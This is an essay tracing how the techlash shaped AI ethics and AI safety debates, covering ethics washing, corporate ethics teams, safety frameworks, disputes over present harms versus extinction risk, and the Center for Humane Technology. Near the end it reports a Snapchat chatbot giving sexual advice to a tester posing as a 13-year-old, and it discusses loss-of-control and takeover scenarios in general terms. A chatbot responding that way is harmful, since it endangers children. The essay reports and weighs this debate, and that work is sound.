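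The peak fell in the year of Cambridge Analytica, but there were other scandals that year. The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), an essay by Rodrigo Ochigame, lists five: Facebook's data breach, Google's Maven contract, Amazon's sale of face recognition to police, Microsoft's contract with US immigration enforcement, and IBM's work on police surveillance in New York. Only the first concerned social media. The other four involved customers using AI for coercion, and employees protested against such contracts. Those protests were part of the broad turn against large technology companies, so the techlash did help to produce the principles, but the backlash against social media seems to have contributed less than the dates suggest.

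### The charge of ethics washing

Ben Wagner, a technology policy researcher in Vienna, made an early version of the critique in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), where he wrote that ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'". He described a conference at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly said how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health records of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for this. Wagner made a similar complaint about the European Commission, which was planning ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so he asked why the Commission didn't just enforce it. He argued that turning rights into ethical advice left people with nothing they could enforce in court.

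Wagner did not reject ethics. He proposed six minimum tests for telling serious programmes from empty ones:

1. Outsiders with a stake take part early and regularly.
2. Someone independent can oversee the work.
3. The organisation explains how and why it reached its decisions.
4. It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify choosing them.
5. Ethics does not replace fundamental rights.
6. The organisation states how its commitments relate to the law, and what happens when they conflict.

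Ochigame made the harsher charge that talk of "ethical AI" served a lobbying strategy. He had worked for 14 months in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, a member of the Partnership on AI. He distinguished between no regulation, moderate rules that require technical adjustments, and rules that restrict or ban a technology. He argued that companies could accept either of the first two, and that "ethical AI" steered the debate away from bans. His main example was face recognition. San Francisco and three other cities had banned government use of it in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington State for a milder law that would require tests for bias.

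Ochigame also described how the Partnership on AI worked in practice. At its launch it said it did not intend to lobby. In November 2018 its staff asked members to help draft a statement to California's Judicial Council about a bill that would abolish cash bail and expand the use of risk scores for deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated the scores as a technical problem that better data could solve, when their own research had led them to oppose the scores altogether. The final version added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame thought the companies gave up little by making this concession, because none of the major ones sold risk-scoring software of this kind.

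Ochigame's evidence about the Partnership is first-hand and specific, but his larger claim, that a corporate lobby "conjured" the field of AI ethics, goes too far. Sweeney's study of Google's advertisements and the first workshops on fairness came before the companies' programmes. Ochigame mentions a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and other Microsoft researchers that arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness. Dwork told him that discriminatory advertising had long troubled her, and that her managers encouraged the work because Microsoft was building a new advertising system and wanted it "free of regulatory problems". In that case the company's interests matched her own concerns. Company money expanded a field that already existed, and probably tilted it towards problems that engineers could fix.

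### What insiders replied

Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees agreed with much of the criticism but stayed in their jobs. One said that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a company a lot of it. Another said that people would ignore any review process that did not add value to their product, because nothing obliged them to follow it. Several wanted government regulation, because companies already knew how to take legal risk seriously. They usually defended their work by arguing that a better review makes a better product, and that someone inside the company can turn an outsider's objection into something an engineer can act on.

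Metcalf and colleagues had no reason to doubt the sincerity of ethics staff. They thought the trouble was that ethics staff shared the rest of the industry's habit of assuming that talented engineers can judge any problem, that every problem has a technical solution, and that the market decides what is possible. Ethics then becomes a checklist, and the matter looks closed once someone has completed it. They compared this with the NASA engineers who followed their risk procedures responsibly for years and came to accept the faults that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

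The interviews also suggest that these programmes are hard to judge, because companies rarely talk about the products they decided not to launch. Outsiders see an ethics team's failures but almost none of its successes, so they will tend to think worse of it than it deserves.

Other scholars warned against treating all the programmes alike. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed activists, academics and people in industry, and found that firms varied considerably in how they used ethics. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted that companies were using the word "ethics" to resist regulation, but objected to critics who dismissed ethics itself as a result, since they too needed moral arguments, if only to explain why a ban would be right.

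### Facebook's Responsible AI team

The most detailed account is of Facebook, in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), a report for MIT Technology Review. Weeks after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, Facebook's chief technology officer asked Quiñonero Candela, who had built some of the company's first systems for matching content to users, to start a team to study how its algorithms affected society. The team began with five people and discussed ideas such as hiding extreme comments by default to reduce polarisation. It got few resources because its proposals would not have helped Facebook grow, and some would have slowed its growth.

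In August 2018 President Trump and other Republicans accused the platforms of bias against conservatives. On September 20 Mark Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela to ask what he knew about AI bias and how to remove it from Facebook's content moderation. From then on the team made bias its priority and had more money and staff. Hao reports that neither this team nor the larger Responsible AI team it later joined ever had the job of changing the recommendation systems to limit misinformation. She found no team with that job in Facebook's list of its other projects.

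The team's main product was Fairness Flow, a tool that compares how accurate a model is for different groups of users. It can show that a face detector works badly on dark skin, but it is nearly useless for finding out whether a feed is bad for everybody. If a model predicts equally well which false stories men and women will share, it passes the test, and the feed can go on promoting those stories to both. Ellery Roberts Biddle of Ranking Digital Rights, a non-profit, asked about invitations to extremist groups: "If everyone gets the recommendation, does that mean it was fair?" According to an internal Facebook presentation from 2016, 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's recommendation tools.

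Hao also describes a dispute over what fairness meant. If 60 of every 1,000 conservative posts were false, and 30 of every 1,000 liberal posts, a perfect detector would flag exactly those posts. Under the Responsible AI team's guidelines, this would be fair because the model is responding to a real difference. By Hao's account, members of Facebook's policy team insisted that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. To meet that standard, the detector would have to miss half of the false conservative posts or flag some true liberal ones. A former researcher told Hao that the policy team had blocked a medical misinformation detector on these grounds, and that the change the team demanded would have made the detector pointless.

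Facebook disputed Hao's account of its motives and said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do". Several of her sources were anonymous. Ochigame's chronology also complicates her story, since Facebook had announced Fairness Flow in May 2018, months before Trump's complaint and the meeting with Zuckerberg. The team was already interested in bias, though the meeting may explain why it focused on bias at the expense of everything else. Hao also treats it as settled that engagement-driven feeds polarise people, but later experiments have cast doubt on this. When she asked Quiñonero Candela whether algorithms had really done nothing to worsen lies and hate speech, he said he didn't know. His answer fairly described the evidence, though Hao presents it as an evasion. Facebook's failure to ask its ethics team to investigate is more damaging than his answer, because the company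 had the data to find out.

Twitter showed that a company could study its own product and release the results even when they were embarrassing. In 2021 its researchers, including Belli, published a comparison of users who had the ranked feed with a randomly chosen group of nearly two million accounts that had kept the time-ordered one. In six of the seven countries they studied, the ranking algorithm boosted politicians on the right more than those on the left.

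### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Google had hired one of its critics, Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru had tested commercial face analysis software in *Gender Shades*. In 2020 she, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which discussed the energy needed to train large language models, the biases in text collections too large for anyone to inspect, and the risk that people would mistake fluent output for understanding.

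Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google did not tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. In early December Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work, including recent progress in making models more efficient.

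More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter protesting Gebru's dismissal. The AI Index ranked the dismissal second among the year's most-covered stories about AI ethics, behind a policy paper from the European Commission. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, saying she had copied confidential files. The main academic conference on fairness and accountability suspended Google's sponsorship. Gebru started her own research institute at the end of 2021 with money from charitable foundations.

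Until then, critics had mostly inferred that companies would restrain ethics researchers whose findings threatened the business. This dispute gave them a famous example. It was about language models, on which Google's future was coming to depend, rather than social media feeds. It brought the techlash's distrust of companies that study themselves into the debate over these models two years before ChatGPT.

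### The cuts

Many of the programmes did not last. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and within days dismissed nearly all of its ethics team. Microsoft laid off the last members of its Ethics and Society team in early 2023, while it was adding OpenAI's models to its products, though it kept a separate office that sets its rules for AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to work on generative AI. The most concrete result of the Maven protest was Google's promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Google deleted that promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

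Outside researchers also lost access. Belli lists three cases: Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising in 2021, Twitter began charging academics up to tens of thousands of dollars a month for data in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Some of the cuts have ordinary explanations, since Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's whole workforce. But Wagner's critique applies even without bad motives, because a new owner or strategy can end any commitment that nothing outside the company enforces.

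### Do today's safety frameworks meet the same objection?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now publish safety frameworks. These describe dangerous abilities that a model might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, along with how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will use if it finds them. The frameworks are much more specific than a principle like "be socially beneficial", and an outsider can compare a company's test results with what it promised to do.

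Belli thinks the old objection still applies. A company chooses the tests, defines harmful behaviour, and writes and publishes the framework, and nobody else has to confirm the results. He says that even the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, the most meaningful laws so far, depend mainly on such self-assessments. He adds that chatbots are harder for outsiders to check than feeds were, because researchers could collect what a feed showed to public accounts, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation.

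On Wagner's tests, the frameworks do fairly well at explaining decisions but less well at keeping standards stable, because companies can rewrite them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI added to its framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The frameworks do worst on independent oversight. Government institutes and private evaluators test some models before release, but usually at the company's invitation, and social media companies withdrew similar invitations.

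The companies' main answer is that the frameworks are a first draft of regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023 that such policies were meant as a prototype for rules, not a substitute. Anthropic's later support for SB 53, which lets California fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, suggests that the company was not only trying to avoid regulation.

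But Ochigame had an answer to this in 2019. He expected large companies to accept mild regulation, and perhaps even prefer it to none, because they can afford compliance specialists that smaller rivals cannot. On his view, supporting a law that lets each company write its own safety standard proves little. A harder test would be a law under which someone else sets the standard and can stop a product that fails it. Belli proposes something similar, based on European food law, which defines "safe", makes the seller responsible for meeting that definition, and has public inspectors take samples.

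## The dispute over present harms and future catastrophe

The safety frameworks that AI companies now publish deal mainly with catastrophes that have not happened. Many people in AI ethics object that this focus neglects the harm existing systems already do. Many in AI safety reply that losing control of a far more capable system would be worse than all of that harm. The dispute predates the techlash, but the techlash gave both sides the same example to argue over and probably made AI ethics researchers more inclined to suspect the motives of executives who warned of extinction.

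### Presentists and futurists

Baum (2016), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists a month before Trump's election, described two groups of AI experts. One feared that superintelligent computers might take over the world and kill everyone. The other dismissed this fear as speculative and preferred to work on existing and near-future AI.

Seth Baum, who works on global catastrophic risks, later named the groups "futurists" and "presentists". In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) traced the presentists to the "AI winter", the lean period after early predictions of human-level machines had failed, when most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems and learned to avoid grand forecasts. The dispute sharpened in the 2010s because machine learning had begun to work much better and because Bostrom's *Superintelligence*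 had led a serious audience to consider the futurists' views. None of these causes involves social media. Baum also pointed to a similar divide among nanotechnology researchers.

His main example of a presentist was Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft. In June 2016 she wrote in the New York Times that worrying about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems" with AI. She complained that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars while discrimination was being built into systems that shape how people are "categorized and advertised to". Targeted advertising was already part of the case against the futurists months before ProPublica tested Facebook's housing advertisements.

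Baum thought both sides could start from the same moral principle, that everyone's life counts equally. Presentists apply it to people whom courts and employers treat unfairly now. Futurists also apply it to future people, who might vastly outnumber those alive today, and conclude that even a small chance of losing the whole future outweighs most present problems. Baum admitted that this conclusion can seem harsh. He proposed instead dividing researchers into those who care how AI affects society and those who pursue AI for its intellectual interest, and he hoped that presentists and futurists in the first group would work together.

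### Four questions behind two labels

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also called the divide a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that policies and collaborations developed for current problems could strongly affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on those problems could learn from the forecasting and contingency planning of people focused on long-term risks.

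Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and questioned the labels themselves. They argued that "near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate choices about what to study:

- **Capabilities:** the AI systems of today, or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** immediate effects on society, or effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** problems that researchers understand fairly well, or more speculative ones.
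- **Extremity:** problems of every size, or mainly those that could be very large.

The differences between present and future concerns are matters of degree, and confusing them leads people to argue past one another. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni tried to answer Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence any time soon. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two sides really disagreed about how important and useful it was to work on the problem now.

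They listed data privacy as a typical near-term issue, citing Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, one of the best-known books of the techlash. But they also asked what would happen in the long run as AI changed people's expectations of privacy. Other complaints about social media are just as hard to file under one label. On the evidence so far, a rough placing would be:

| Harm | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
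|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed audiences for job and housing advertisements | Current | Mostly immediate | High | Moderate |
| Loss of privacy | Current | Immediate, but may change what people accept for decades | High for the data collection, low for its later effects | Moderate |
| Recommendations that make viewers extreme | Current | Months or years | Low for most viewers | Usually small, but grave if it leads to violence |
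| Lasting damage to democracy | Current | Decades | Low | Very large |

All four come from current systems, so people usually call them near-term. Yet lasting damage to democracy is about as speculative as many of the futurists' worries, and nearly as large. Anyone who dismisses superintelligence for lack of evidence should be equally skeptical that feeds are destroying democracy, though people who care most about extreme outcomes have no reason to ignore that claim merely because the software is simple. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research in this neglected area, the later effects of present and near-future systems.

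The labels "near-term" and "long-term" have also become less accurate. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) pointed out that bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, while uncontrollable AI might do serious harm within a decade. They added that "near-term" can sound like an accusation of short-sightedness and "long-term" like self-congratulation.

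### One example, two lessons

AI safety researchers saw the social media feed as a small, early example of a system optimizing for the wrong goal. Russell described that system as "a few lines of code".

AI ethics researchers saw social media as evidence that existing systems, controlled by unrestrained companies, were already doing serious harm. They later made much the same argument about chatbots. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," and accused AI companies of "rapidly centralizing power and increasing social inequities". In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) similarly describe AI safety researchers as tending to blame a badly specified objective, and AI ethics researchers as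 asking whose interests the objective served.

Both explanations can be true of the same feed, since Facebook's formula rewarded the wrong thing and Facebook chose that formula. The proposed remedies also depend on each other. A penalty like the one Carroll and colleagues designed reduces engagement, so a company might not adopt one unless a law required it, but legislators could not write that law until someone had worked out what it should require.

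More examples from social media were unlikely to end the dispute, because the two sides disagree mainly about the future. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to identify the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that guests had reached in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of these, 209 concerned existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. On that subject, optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about present facts, but they differed over forecasts and over what would cause what. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both considered extinction unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology, but they disagreed about how fast it would advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

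The podcast's guests were optimists and pessimists about AI, not representatives of AI ethics and AI safety. But according to Bristow and colleagues, one of the main differences between those communities is also how likely each thinks AI is to escape human control. YouTube's effect on its viewers in 2016 has little bearing on that question.

### The letters of 2023

On March 28, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

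The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper at the centre of Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru and three co-authors objected within three days. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, which also reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. In a joint statement, the four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said it addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, a flood of synthetic media that endangered the "information ecosystem", and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products produced.

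The two documents had more in common than the quarrel suggested. The letter also warned of political disruption, "especially to democracy", and said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make the important decisions. Gebru and colleagues quoted that line with approval, though they did not want academics funded by Silicon Valley to make the decisions either. By then, both sides shared the distrust of technology executives that was the most general lesson of the techlash.

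Two months later, the executives themselves issued a warning. Goudarzi (2023) reported that on May 30, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk to pandemics and nuclear war.

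*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects some of the angry replies. The law professor Ryan Calo wrote that if AI threatened humanity, it would do so by worsening inequality, the exploitation of natural resources and the "lack of integrity in information". Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, called the statement "openly regulatory interference" and thought its real purpose was to slow or weaken the European Union's AI Act. Emily Bender said that people who worried about extinction were "not natural allies" of those concerned with real harms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes disdain from the other side too, in Hinton's remark that Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious".

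In 2016, Crawford had complained that fear of superintelligence took up attention and money. Critics now also accused companies of spreading that fear deliberately to influence regulation. Years of complaints about ethics washing must have made this accusation easier to believe, and that is the most plausible effect of the techlash on the dispute. But the evidence for it is circumstantial. Executives who called their own product a possible cause of extinction while continuing to build it would have aroused suspicion anyway.

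The accusation is also hard to test. Bryson suspected the signatories both of obstructing regulation and of wanting new regulatory institutions that would protect their position, so a company could confirm her suspicions by either opposing or supporting a law.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

The distraction argument is that attention, money and talent are limited, so whatever goes to a hypothetical catastrophe is not available for people whom AI is harming now. The argument does not depend on anyone's motives. The journal Nature made it in a June 2023 editorial, telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

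In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one version, critics say such talk produces hype and investment. To show that this is a distraction, they would have to establish that hype and investment have increased, that talk of extinction caused the increase, and that the increase leaves less attention for present harms. Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the investment and the fear. They also doubt the last step, because companies still worry a great deal about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

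The best direct test measured public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

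Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. If talk of catastrophe distracts people, those who read about existential threats should have worried less about immediate harms than the control group did. The differences from the control group were:

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
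| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would be serious (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi corrected for having tested many hypotheses, which makes some false positives likely. Only the increases of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 clearly remained statistically significant. The headlines made people more worried about existential harm and, in February, slightly more worried about immediate harm too. The only result that favours the distraction argument, the drop of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, all the groups also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

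This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But a participant can rate both dangers highly, while a foundation cannot spend the same money on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

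There is less evidence about institutions. Existential risk gained political attention in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, mentions discussions in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government's summit on AI safety that November. But nobody has shown that officials would otherwise have spent the time on discrimination or labour conditions, and they might have spent it on something unrelated to AI. Bristow and colleagues report that AI ethics researchers believe the AI safety side has more money and influence, and that some people in AI safety dispute this.

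Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to distract the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Other researchers have tried to show that the two sides worry about different parts of the same process. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued that the social and political harms of today's AI could worsen other existential risks, even if nobody ever builds a superintelligent machine.

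Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a fuller version. In the usual picture of AI catastrophe, which she calls "decisive," one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In her "accumulative" alternative, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission does little harm by itself.

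Her illustration is set in 2040 and called "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. AI assistants in recommender systems continually tailor their manipulation to each user. Fabricated material becomes so common that rational public debate is barely possible. Hackers who once broke into household devices now use them to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these, but together they leave it too weak to withstand a further shock.

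Manipulation, surveillance and disinformation were central complaints of the techlash. Russell had used social media as an analogy for a later catastrophe, but in Kasirzadeh's account similar harms help to cause one. Her argument therefore depends more than his on how severe these harms are. Experiments have mostly found that changing a social media feed has little effect on people's opinions over a few months, and nobody knows whether such effects add up over decades or fade. Her scenario, MISTER, also assumes that harms spread from one part of society to another faster than people can repair them. She does not estimate how likely that is, so critics who reject superintelligence as speculative could reject her scenario for the same reason.

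Even people who accept her account have to decide what to work on first. Those who expect uncontrollable AI within a few years will not prioritize a slow decline, and those who think it impossible will see no need to mention extinction to justify privacy laws.

Sætra and Danaher suggest treating the choice between present and future harms as ordinary risk management. A chemical company plans for spills next week and for the eventual loss of its market, and nobody thinks one plan makes the other pointless. In their provisional chart of AI risks, extinction is unlikely but has the greatest impact, while discrimination is almost certain but has a smaller impact. They concede that this will not satisfy critics who think merely putting extinction on the chart serves AI companies' interests.

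Some campaigners are already concerned about both present harms and long-term risks. AlgorithmWatch works mainly on current harms. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says the group takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making human-level AI the sole focus.

### How separate are the two literatures?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide using 6,442 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified the papers by vocabulary, counting 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. They then examined co-authorship and found that, by their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. They call this evidence of a "schism".

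Their own data make the schism look less severe. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record and so did not belong wholly to either side. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the links between the communities depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors joining safety researchers to ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than any hostility between the sides. Distance within the network is better evidence of separation, as only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

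For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. The model classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields. But a paper could receive the lowest score just for not mentioning the other field, and most specialised papers have no reason to mention it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two fields share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

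Of the papers that did engage with the other field, 72 acknowledged it without seriously connecting the two, 59 tried to bring the fields together, and 32 were openly confrontational. The confrontational papers came more often from AI ethics, and the other two kinds came more often from AI safety. Fewer than one in a hundred of all the papers attacked the other side. Much of the dispute took place outside the papers, as when Calo responded to the extinction statement on Twitter and Bryson responded on Twitter and LinkedIn.

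## The Center for Humane Technology's move from social media to AI

The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit in San Francisco, campaigned first against social media and then against the way companies were releasing AI. Its co-founder Tristan Harris spent years warning that phones and feeds were built to capture people's attention. In March 2023 he and another co-founder, Aza Raskin, began giving a talk about chatbots in which they said they were applying the lessons of social media. Their statement makes the link between the two campaigns explicit, but it is less clear how well those lessons fit AI.

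### From Google to Netflix

Harris told his story in a 2025 podcast interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025). He had founded a company whose software gave readers of news sites extra information, and found that publishers cared only whether it kept people on the page. Google bought the company and put him on the Gmail team. When a colleague casually suggested making phones buzz for every new email, Harris wrote a slide deck of more than 130 pages asking Google to minimise distraction. He sent it to about 50 friends, and by his account some 500 people had it open at once the next day. In 2013, Google let him stay on as a "design ethicist".

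Harris went on to lead an advocacy group called Time Well Spent, and co-founded the Center in 2018. *Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself*, a 2018 Guardian essay by Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel, describes how quickly the industry took up his language. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would aim for "time well spent" instead of total time, and that April a photographer captured the phrase in Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing. Time spent on Facebook fell by around 5%, or 50 million hours a day. But the same overhaul heavily favoured reshared posts, which was not what Harris had campaigned for.

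In April 2019 the Center gathered more than 300 people in a San Francisco concert hall, including co-founders of Apple, Pinterest and Craigslist and vice-presidents of Google and Facebook, according to Longreads' *Can Tech Become Ethical if It Learns to Be Mindful First* (2019). In September 2020 Netflix released *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about the harms of social media in which Harris was the most prominent voice.

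### The argument of "The AI Dilemma"

In spring 2023, people inside the AI industry approached the group with their concerns, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, which dates the resulting talk to March 9. Harris and Raskin argued in four steps:

1. Social media was humanity's "first contact" with AI, and humanity lost.
2. Generative models, which produce text, images and sound, are the second contact, and they are far more powerful.
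3. The underlying cause both times is a race between companies, which no company can stop alone.
4. Society should therefore slow the public release of these models before they become "entangled" with everything else, as social media did.

It is fair to call a social media feed AI, but whether humanity "lost" to it depends on evidence about social media's effects, and the talk gave little. Harris blamed engagement-maximising software for addiction, shortened attention spans, the sexualisation of children, polarisation, fake news and the "breakdown of democracy". He also said that YouTube's recommendations had sent people into "rabbit holes". Most of the research on YouTube and Facebook found much weaker effects on people's politics than Harris claimed. He has not softened the claim, and in 2025 he said that this "baby AI" had been enough to wreck democracy.

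Even if he were right about all of this, the analogy between feeds and chatbots would still be weak, because the talk described them as doing harm in different ways. Feeds did harm by maximising engagement. Harris said the new models were not optimising for anything in particular, and that the danger lay in what people could do with them, such as cloning a voice from three seconds of audio or writing code to break into an email server. Misuse of that kind has little to do with how Facebook ranks posts. The analogy works better for what Raskin called the "race to intimacy", in which companies compete to own the chatbot a person confides in, because the objective is again engagement. Raskin tested Snapchat's new chatbot by posing as a 13-year-old about to go away with a man 18 years older, and it suggested candles and music for the child's first sexual experience.

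The case for a second contact rested mostly on claims about AI, and their record is mixed. Raskin said that 2024 would be "the last human election", after which whoever had more computing power would win. AI played a much smaller part in that year's elections than his forecast implied. His claim that AI would help build stronger AI has held up better. By late 2025, Harris was saying that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the code at the leading laboratories.

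The talk's central idea is the race between companies. Suppose two companies would both prefer to test a chatbot for another year, but each expects to lose most of the market if the other releases first. Both will release early, and appeals to either one's conscience will achieve little. Harris and Raskin had good examples from the weeks before the talk, when Microsoft was adding its chatbot to the Windows taskbar and Snapchat was offering one to teenagers. They also pointed out that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook took four and a half years, but that is better evidence of demand than of a race between companies. The race explains less about social media than they suggested, because a company with no rivals would still earn more from advertisements if people scrolled for longer.

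They proposed slowing public release while research continued and requiring developers to show that a model was safe. They also relayed suggestions that companies should check who is getting access to a model and be liable if it leaks. The argument for acting early draws on the history of social media regulation, and it is plausible, since a service is hard to restrict once schools, newspapers and political campaigns depend on it. But early rules have to be written with less knowledge. In 2010, a legislator would have had little idea which harms of social media feeds to prevent, and researchers still disagree.

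### The survey of AI researchers

Near the start of the talk, Harris said that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they couldn't control AI. He asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. He and Raskin later said they had not come to talk about the "AGI apocalypse", meaning a takeover by machines smarter than people, but Harris repeated the figure near the end.

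The figure came from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them replied, or 17%. Three of its questions bear on Harris's claim:

| What respondents estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
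| Probability that human inability to control AI causes the same | 10% |
| Probability that the long-run effect of machines better and cheaper than people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |

Harris used the 10% figure but left out disempowerment, which would be serious but could leave people alive. The figure is also higher than the answer to a broader question about extinction from AI. The two answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways it might cause extinction. AI Impacts thought the difference might be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or to the tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one.

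It would have been nearly right to say that half of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%. On that question, 48% did, though 25% gave zero.

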